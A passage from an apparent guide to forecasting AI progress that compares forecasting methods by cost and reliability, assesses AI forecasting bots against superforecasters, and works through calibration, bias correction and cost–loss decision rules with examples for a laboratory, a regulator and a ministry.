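| Trend line | *One analyst*, but METR's original tasks took over 2,500 hours of timed human work | *Days* | A measured series, *basic statistics* | *No longer than the series itself* | *High* | *High while testers continue the series* |
| Scaling law | Small training runs, for GPT-4 with at most a thousandth of the final computing power | *Weeks* | Access to training runs, *specialist engineers* | *The next model* | *Medium* | *High for developers* |
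| Survey | 2,778 respondents at $50 each, or about $139,000 (AI Impacts, 2023) | 21 months from questions to publication (December 2024 survey) | A list of experts, *skill in wording questions* | *Decades, with little reliability* | *High, if the question is quoted too* | Four surveys from 2016 to 2024 |
| Tournament | 169 participants, dozens of hours each (2022) | Five months, then years for the outcomes | Checkable questions, *experienced organisers* | *Up to about three years* | *Medium* | *Low* |
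| Expert panel | Up to $738,000 a year in fees (LEAP) | *One to two months per round* | *Experts willing to stay for years* | *A few years* | *High* | A new survey about once a month |
| Model | *A few specialists* | *Months* | Estimates of every input, *programming* | *Decades, if the inputs hold* | *Low* | *High once the code exists* |
| Scenario | *A few writers and reviewers* | *Months* | *Broad knowledge, no data series* | *Decades, as preparation* | *High* | *Low, because events date the story* |

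Extending a trend line costs a forecaster little, mainly because METR or Epoch AI has already paid for the measurements. If they stop measuring, the forecaster has to find another data series or pay for new tests.

Large surveys are often poor value for someone who only wants a date. In Armstrong's view, ten unbiased political experts would probably forecast an election as well as the 1,000 to 2,000 voters that some researchers had asked to predict the winner. In one study he cites, 73% and 90% of 58 experts correctly predicted the results of two Oregon referendums, compared with 63% and 61% of 283 voters. AI researchers have no comparable record on AI, so they could all be wrong whether a survey asks ten of them or 2,778. Ten experts would cost $20,000 a year at LEAP's rates. A larger sample is worth paying for when the aim is to measure what the profession thinks.

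Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 12 specialists to score methods of forecasting AI from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Extrapolation scored 4.07 for importance and 4.40 for feasibility. Theoretical models scored nearly as high for importance (3.98) but lower for feasibility (3.30), while tournaments scored 3.93 for feasibility but only 2.99 for importance. Methods that combine statistics with judgement scored highest for importance, at 4.52. These scores are little more than a few informed opinions, since only five to eight people scored each of these methods. They also did so before most of the AI benchmarks and tournaments in this comparison existed.

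### When a method is infeasible

Some methods cannot give an answer at any reasonable price.

A trend line needs several measurements of the same thing, and a new benchmark may have only two. Armstrong describes an experiment by Bailey and Gupta on how quickly groups learned to assemble a construction toy. People who had seen the times for two or four attempts predicted the next ones better than two statistical formulas did. With six attempts there was little difference, and with eight the formulas were better. These cutoffs won't transfer exactly to AI, but a forecaster with three benchmark scores should probably ask experts as well as fit a trend line.

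**No human comparison.** A forecast that AI will match people at a task can be checked only if someone has measured how well people do it. The hypothetical programming test in the section on wording forecasts needs 400 attempts of up to eight hours each. At $50 an hour, that costs at most $160,000. If each task took a working month of 167 hours, the test would cost about $3.3 million. Each programmer would also need ten months to complete ten tasks, and by then developers would have replaced the AI systems being tested. METR has the same difficulty on a smaller scale with its longest tasks.

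Outsiders could not have used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's performance because OpenAI kept secret how much computing power it used to train the model. This obstacle is legal and commercial rather than scientific, since a government could require developers to disclose such figures.

The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was no help to anyone who had to decide before September 2026. The 2022 tournament produced its forecasts within five months, but most of its questions were still unresolved in mid-2025. A planner who wanted to see which group was more accurate before trusting either would have waited almost three years for a partial answer. The safest approach is to exclude every method that would finish after the decision date, then compare the rest on accuracy.

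### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts for less money than teams of human experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In autumn 2025, the most successful bots in a Metaculus tournament cost about $1.40 per question to run. At that price, a regulator could ask one question about each of 50 versions of a rule for $70.

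The best-known evidence that these cheap forecasts are also good comes from ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions, according to Dominus, the pseudonymous writer who reanalysed its results. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and forecasters see the market price alongside each one. A computer program generates the other half from data such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia.

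The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. A test comparing the accuracy of the best system, from Cassi AI, with that of superforecasters gave p = 0.41, so the data show no clear difference between them. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because noise could hide a small difference. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

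Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had raised objections earlier in the year, while superforecasters still led the overall ranking. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects several of them from superforecasters on the LEAP panel:

- The human forecasts date from 2024. AI systems answer newer questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.
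- Many questions are about subjects with plenty of data, such as finance and weather, where AI has an advantage.
- Developers enter many AI systems, so one may eventually come out ahead by chance.

The first objection is the most serious, because only 39 superforecasters took part, on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should largely settle the matter. On a preliminary leaderboard for questions generated from data, 17 AI entries now rank above the superforecasters, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it was, at least for those questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but that doesn't make the objections wrong.

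The reanalysis by Dominus matters more to someone with a question of their own, because it shows how much of a high score on the market questions can come from the market price. Scores run up to 100, and higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
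| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the standard models did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. They also lacked the search tools that specialised systems use, so the result doesn't show that Cassi AI's system would do as badly. But most questions that a laboratory or ministry needs answered have no market price, so a score achieved with market prices may not carry over to them.

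From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a test that avoided part of this problem by hiding the human forecasts from the bots. It compared a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record, with a team of the ten best bots on 99 new questions. The professionals had three days per question and the bots had an hour and a half. The score was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The average was −1.25, a narrow win for the professionals that could easily be luck (p = 0.247). In the second quarter of 2025, it had been −20. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 69%.

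The bots nearly matched the professionals only when they worked as a team. Nine of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot. Adding bots improved the team up to about ten, but larger teams did worse because the added bots were weaker. Someone who buys forecasts from a single AI system therefore gets less accurate forecasts than the team's.

None of this tests long-range forecasts about AI. The questions in Metaculus' tournament resolved by May 2026, within a few months of being asked, and only some were about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that forecast has not yet resolved.

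How people prompt these systems may add to the problem. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for elections and oil prices but bad for AI benchmarks, where scores have often changed fast. Telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem either. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises its estimates for everything related to AI without working out the implications.

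AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, so the 50 cheap answers about a rule could be poor. For now, AI forecasters are best used for a quick second opinion on questions that will resolve within a few months.

### A laboratory sizing a training run

Three hypothetical decisions show how the criteria work together. In the first, a laboratory must choose between spending $200 million to train a model and $20 million to train a smaller one. The best method is a scaling law, followed by a trend line of benchmark scores. Access to data is the deciding criterion.

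The laboratory can train three small models with a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the large run's computing power. If cost is proportional to computing power, they would cost $20,000, $200,000 and $2 million, which together is about 1% of the cost of the large run. A trend line would cost almost nothing, but it predicts how good the best models will be by a certain date. The laboratory needs to know how ten times more computing power will affect its own model.

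With the numbers from the earlier scaling-law example, increasing computing power from 100,000 to 1,000,000 units lowers the predicted loss from 2.16 to 2.02. Whether that is worth $180 million depends on what the improvement lets the model do, which scaling laws predict much less reliably than loss. If the investment depends on one particular ability, such as finding faults in software, the laboratory should also test partly trained versions during the large run and decide beforehand which result would lead it to stop.

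### A regulator setting a threshold for next year

A regulator is writing a rule in October 2026 that will require outside tests of the most capable AI systems throughout 2027. It must choose the score above which the rule applies, and companies may challenge its choice in court. A trend line is the best method, and an expert panel is second best. Both could be ready in time, but a trend line is easier to explain because the companies can check the regulator's arithmetic, while they can't check the thinking of 300 experts.

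METR's time horizons are unsuitable because they are unreliable for the newest systems, but the Epoch Capabilities Index still works. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on it in September 2026, and the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 8 before April 2024.

| Threshold | First system above it at 14 points a year | At 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
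| 180 | August 2027 | April 2028 |

With a threshold of 180, the rule might not apply to any system in 2027. It would probably apply from about the start of the year on either trend if the threshold were 170, so the regulator can choose 170 without deciding which trend is right. The regulator should also have its testers ready in January.

A general index could miss a dangerous ability in one field. If the rule were about AI help with biological weapons, the regulator might have no public data series to use, and the panel would be the better choice. A dozen specialists who can answer within a month would be enough.

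### A ministry planning for 2040

A labour ministry is deciding whether to build 20 colleges to train office staff. The colleges would open in 2031, and most of their early students would still be working long after 2040. Scenarios are the best method here and an expert survey is second best, because the ministry has to look 14 years ahead just to reach 2040. That is about twice the period covered by METR's time-horizon series, and no method has a proven record of forecasting AI that far ahead.

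The ministry could write three scenarios. In the first, AI can do most office work by 2030 and employers adopt it quickly. In the second, AI can do the same work by 2030 but adoption takes until 2045. In the third, progress stalls. Colleges that teach only office administration make sense if progress stalls, are risky if adoption is slow and are a waste if adoption is fast. Buildings that suit many subjects, combined with one-year courses instead of three-year ones, cost more at first but are useful in all three scenarios.

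Delta Scan is a precedent for this. The British government used its papers to test strategic assumptions and to choose trigger points to watch. The National Research Council criticised it for presenting a single view of the future. The ministry avoids this problem by writing three. It should also choose its own trigger points and set dates to review them. One trigger point could be the share of working hours in which people use generative AI.

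The ministry should also allow for its own delays. Armstrong recounts that a team designing a school curriculum in Israel expected to need 18 to 30 months for its proposal to the education ministry, but took eight years to finish the project. If the colleges open five years late, the first students will graduate into the labour market of the late 2030s, and the ministry will have had several more years to see which scenario is closest.

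If the ministry had to permanently fix the number of places now, it would need probabilities as well as scenarios to weigh the possible losses. The survey would be the best available source of these, despite its faults. But the dates in the 2023 survey run from 2040 to 2116, depending on the question and its wording. If the right number of places differs greatly across that range, the ministry should spend money on making the plan reversible before paying for another forecast.

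## Deciding how much confidence a forecast deserves

A forecaster's 90% interval deserves 90% confidence if their earlier 90% intervals contained the result about nine times in ten, on similar questions, equally far ahead and under similar conditions. Forecasters rarely have such a record, so the user has to adjust the stated probability.

### From a stated interval to a level of trust

The adjustment takes four steps:

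1. Write down the interval and the probability that the forecaster gives it.
2. Check how often the forecaster's past intervals contained the result, and correct the probability or the width.
3. Widen the interval if the new forecast looks further ahead than the old ones did.
4. Estimate the chance that conditions have changed so much that the record no longer applies.

For the second step, an invented forecaster gives 90% intervals, and a user at first expects 90% of them to contain the result. The user can express this as a Beta(9,1) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible hit rate, or coverage, is. The curve has an average of 90% and carries as much weight as ten earlier intervals, nine of which contained the result. Three of the next five intervals contain the result. The user adds the three hits to the first number and the two misses to the second, which gives Beta(12,3).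 The expected hit rate falls to 12 ÷ 15 = 80%.

Five results are weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five 90% intervals about one time in 12, and even after the update, the true hit rate could easily be anywhere from 61% to 94%. The updated estimate also depends on the weight given to the initial trust.

| Weight of the initial trust, in past forecasts | Expected coverage after three hits in five |
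|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 89% |

Someone who knows a forecaster only by reputation should give the forecast a small weight, but a large weight makes sense after dozens of the forecaster's predictions on similar questions have resolved.

Suppose this forecaster predicts that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be 209 in September 2029, with a 90% interval of 202 to 216. The five intervals in the record were for forecasts one year ahead and extended about 5 points on each side. If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval that contains 80% of results must be 1.28 times as wide to contain 90%, so the one-year intervals should have extended 6.4 points on each side. The third step uses the error-growth formula from technology costs. With three to six yearly changes of data, the formula gives a typical error three years ahead that is about twice the error one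 year ahead. A more trustworthy interval for 2029 therefore extends about 13 points on each side, from 196 to 222.

The fourth step, allowing for a break in the trend, has no formula. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and improvement will continue, and they list several things that could stop it, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash. AI systems that speed up AI research could instead push progress above the trend. Suppose the user gives a break a 20% chance, and thinks the wider interval would contain the result 90% of the time without a break but only 30% of the time with one. The overall confidence is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The 20% and 30% are guesses, but writing them down lets a colleague dispute them. This step matters more than the other three combined for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because AGI has no close precedent.

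### When the misses share a cause

Expected coverage falls from 90% to 80% when the two misses are counted as separate failures. If one unexpected advance caused both, the user could count them as a single miss, which gives Beta(12,2) and an expected coverage of 86%. The hits might share a cause as well. If the average correlation among all five errors is 0.5, the five questions are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones under the formula for effective sample size. Updating on 1.7 questions with the same proportion of hits and misses also gives 86%.

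The forecaster therefore keeps more of the user's trust, but the next batch of forecasts is riskier to rely on together. Suppose five new intervals each have a one-in-seven chance of missing. All five will miss in about one batch in 17,000 if their errors are independent, but in one batch in seven if a single cause decides them all. In the second case, a company gets no protection from spreading its bets over the five forecasts.

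Confidence in a forecast also depends on whether the cause of the forecaster's past errors persists. Todd counts three of his own forecasts as inside his intervals and two as misses, both much too slow. He mainly blames two habits, averaging old and new trends and misreading gains in percentage scores, and says he had stopped both by the end of 2025. If he is right, his old misses are weak evidence about his new forecasts. A user can check this by scoring only the forecasts he made afterwards.

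Two of Todd's three hits are also provisional, because the questions about time horizons and revenue stay open until the end of December 2026. His record may not indicate overconfidence. The panel he belongs to asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, and if his intervals used those limits, good calibration would mean hitting about half the time, which is close to his three in five.

### From short questions to long ones

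Most track records cover questions that resolved within a year or two, while many expensive decisions depend on claims about 2040 or later. The 2022 existential-risk tournament offered a first test of whether skill on short-term questions supports claims about long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

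Karger and colleagues report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Neither side of this long dispute can claim that the people who were best at short-range forecasting shared its view.

A person's score on a single event depends only on the probability they gave and on what happens. If forecasters with good and poor short-range accuracy gave similar probabilities for events by 2100, they will get similar scores whatever happens. So if the true correlation is zero, short-range accuracy doesn't help us choose between these people on these questions.

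The true correlation may not be zero, however. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would not be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions, many of them related, also depend partly on luck. If skill and views on risk had a real correlation of 0.25, but skill accounted for only a third of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.14, and the institute could easily have missed it. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, so their skill varied little, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

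The result is even weaker evidence about moderately distant questions on AI capabilities. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) provides some evidence on those, analyzing 69 resolved questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters scored no worse on questions about two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead. A good record on one-year forecasts is therefore a reasonable basis for trusting a two-year forecast, but this comparison doesn't justify trusting a twenty-year one.

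The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. The institute can then compare forecasters' accuracy over the first few years with their accuracy over five to eight, which is a more direct test than comparing accuracy with opinions. Until then, a strong short-range record is good evidence that a forecaster is careful, but it gives little reason to prefer their estimate for 2100.

### Correcting for past underestimation

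Forecasts of AI progress from very different groups have been too low so often that a user might simply raise the next one. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. According to Todd, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

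The errors extend beyond benchmarks and revenue. Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey underestimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical and biological risk. Epoch AI links this to a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts.

Evidence that past forecasts underestimated AI progress may not justify adjusting every forecast upward. Much of it may come from a few surprises that affected many forecasts at once, and question writers tend to choose benchmarks that are about to improve. The forecasts already known to be wrong are also mostly those that predicted too little progress, because a forecast that predicted too much cannot be proven wrong until its deadline.

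Forecasters have also overestimated AI on other measures. Prieto found no bias when he pooled all 69 questions. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubts that all of these measures are relevant, since one tracks supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and most of the questions resolved before or just after the release of ChatGPT. Still, someone who had raised every forecast would have made many of them worse.

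Prieto also mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Someone who acted on that evidence would have lowered the next forecasts shortly before language models began to exceed them.

The 2025 survey allows a small retrospective test of the correction. Suppose that a user in late 2024 had learned from the 2022 tournament and multiplied the odds of each median benchmark forecast by about 1.5 (a rise of 0.4 in log-odds) or 2.2 (a rise of 0.8).

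| Benchmark | Median forecast | Raised by 0.4 | Raised by 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 91.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.9% | 78.4% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 69.1% | 76.9% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 49.9% | 59.7% | 40.7% |
| Average error, in points | 10.1 | 8.6 | 10.1 | |

The smaller correction makes the forecasts slightly more accurate. The larger one improves accuracy on Cybench and OSWorld by as much as it reduces accuracy on the other two. Four results are too few to determine the right size of correction. These respondents were also already more optimistic about AI than most people, so they needed less correction than a panel of superforecasters would have.

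The evidence supports a modest upward correction to benchmark forecasts from groups whose forecasts have repeatedly been too low, if they have not already corrected for this themselves. It does not support the same correction to forecasts of computing power, public opinion or the wider economy. For those, a user who doubts the forecaster should widen the interval on both sides. The likely direction of error can also change. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

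### When agreement adds evidence

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* recommends combining its survey with hardware trends, economic analyses and the views of skilled forecasters, because AI researchers are not known to be skilled at forecasting. This is good advice as long as the sources can be wrong for different reasons.

Suppose two forecasts of a benchmark score each have a typical error of 10 points and no systematic bias. If their errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 7.1 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 9.5 points, and averaging a hundred such forecasts would only reduce that to 9.0.

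Treating related evidence as independent can also make a claim look too certain. A user who starts at 50% and sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false should move to 75%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence justifies 90%. But if the second piece comes from a different analysis of the same data, the user should stay close to 75%.

The match between METR's long-run trend and the expert panel's median for the end of 2026 adds little evidence, because the panellists knew the existing time horizons. An estimate of how much text remains for training would add more, because it could contradict the trend. Sarma and colleagues cite a projection that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers may find substitutes, such as text written by AI, but a forecaster could not learn of the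 possible shortage from the trend line alone.

Vanston also recommends using several approaches together, and his forecast for high-definition television combines them in a different way. In 1993 his firm judged from the state of negotiations that the industry would agree on standards in 1995. Experience with similar products suggested that 1% of households would own a set five years after that, and the firm took the rest of the adoption curve from the history of colour television. Each step used different information, but none checked another. If the standards had come three years late, every later date in the forecast would have been three years too early. Chaining methods like this can answer a question that no single method could, but it doesn't justify the extra trust that two separate methods would if they gave the same date.

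A user can check whether two forecasts are independent by looking for a single discovery that would make both wrong. If one comes easily to mind, such as finding that the new training method stops working, the user should count the two forecasts as little more than one.

### RAND's ratings of signals

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge when AGI will arrive.

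| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power alone does not produce ability |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and participants are not representative |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | A new way of building or training AI could break them |
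| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

According to a note under the ratings, they measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. A "high" rating does not mean that a signal is likely to be right about 2030. For example, we can measure growth in computing power well and still be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive.

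Two of the high ratings are doubtful even as ratings of independence. Sarma and colleagues themselves observe that the companies investing most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm their predictions. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever it believes about AGI.

The shift towards earlier dates has a similar weakness. The survey date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and between 2020 and early 2026 the Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Sarma and colleagues call the methods independent, but they warn elsewhere in the report that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and can make correlated errors. The surveyed researchers and Metaculus forecasters had also seen the same new systems. How strongly the shift counts as evidence about AGI depends on how good their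 reasons were for changing their forecasts.

Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report, so they were writing about signals that those companies produce. The researchers noticed no consistent slant but acknowledge that the models could share blind spots. The ratings are most useful as a checklist of signals to look at, with users judging for themselves how much the signals overlap.

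### When a forecast should change a decision

How much accuracy a user needs depends on the decision. If acting costs C and avoids a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper when:

p > C ÷ L

Suppose that in late 2022 the organisers of an online mathematics contest are worried about cheating. Moving the contest into supervised halls would cost $1 million. If they keep it online and AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, they expect to lose $20 million in sponsorship. Moving is therefore worth the cost if the probability of AI reaching that level by then is above 5%.

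The tournament's superforecasters gave this event a 2.3% chance, which makes the expected loss $460,000, so organisers who trusted them would stay online. The experts gave it 8.6%, which raises the expected loss to $1.72 million, enough for organisers who trusted them to pay for the halls. The groups' average probabilities for the tournament's four AI outcomes were further apart, at 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. But both averages are above 5%, so a decision with that threshold would be the same whichever group was right.

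How much organisers trust a forecast can also determine whether they should act, because distrusting a low probability often means raising it. Organisers might mostly believe the superforecasters but see a one in ten chance that this group misunderstands AI, and put the probability at 40% in that case. Their own estimate is then 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.1%, and they should act.

The rule is only as reliable as the cost estimates put into it. If supervised halls would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%, and even the experts' forecast no longer justifies the halls. Sarma and colleagues point out that some costs of precaution are hard to see, such as research that nobody pursues because of a badly designed rule. They also warn that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

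For very small probabilities, the wording of the question can affect an estimate more than the arithmetic does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. A difference that large could put one answer far above a user's threshold and another far below it.

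When the probability is this uncertain, it helps to look for actions that cost little or would be useful whether or not the forecast is right. Sarma and colleagues favour building the expertise to test AI systems, which a government would need whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. Such actions lower C, and so lower the probability a forecast must reach to justify acting. Waiting is sensible only if the response can be ready in time. For example, a government can watch employment figures before it pays for retraining, but it may need years to pass the laws and set up the programmes.

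### Forecasts that change what they predict

In the cost–loss rule, p is fixed, but publishing a forecast can change it, as happened when chipmakers adopted Moore's law as a target. Forecasts of early AGI may do the same by attracting money and researchers. Sarma and colleagues add that these forecasts may provoke regulation that slows AI down, and that forecasts of slow progress may reduce investment or make governments complacent.

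A forecaster's track record is a less reliable guide to how much to trust them when their forecasts change what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year. In response, the government strengthens its defences, which cuts the risk to 10%, and no attack happens. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.09, which is worse than the 0.0025 of a rival who said 5% and persuaded nobody to act, even though only the first forecast was useful.

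When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always claim that the warning prevented it. Forecasters can rule out this excuse by stating two probabilities in advance, for example 30% without new defences and 10% with them. The scorer then uses only the probability whose condition came true. For this to work, the forecaster has to name the condition, and what would count as meeting it, before anyone acts.
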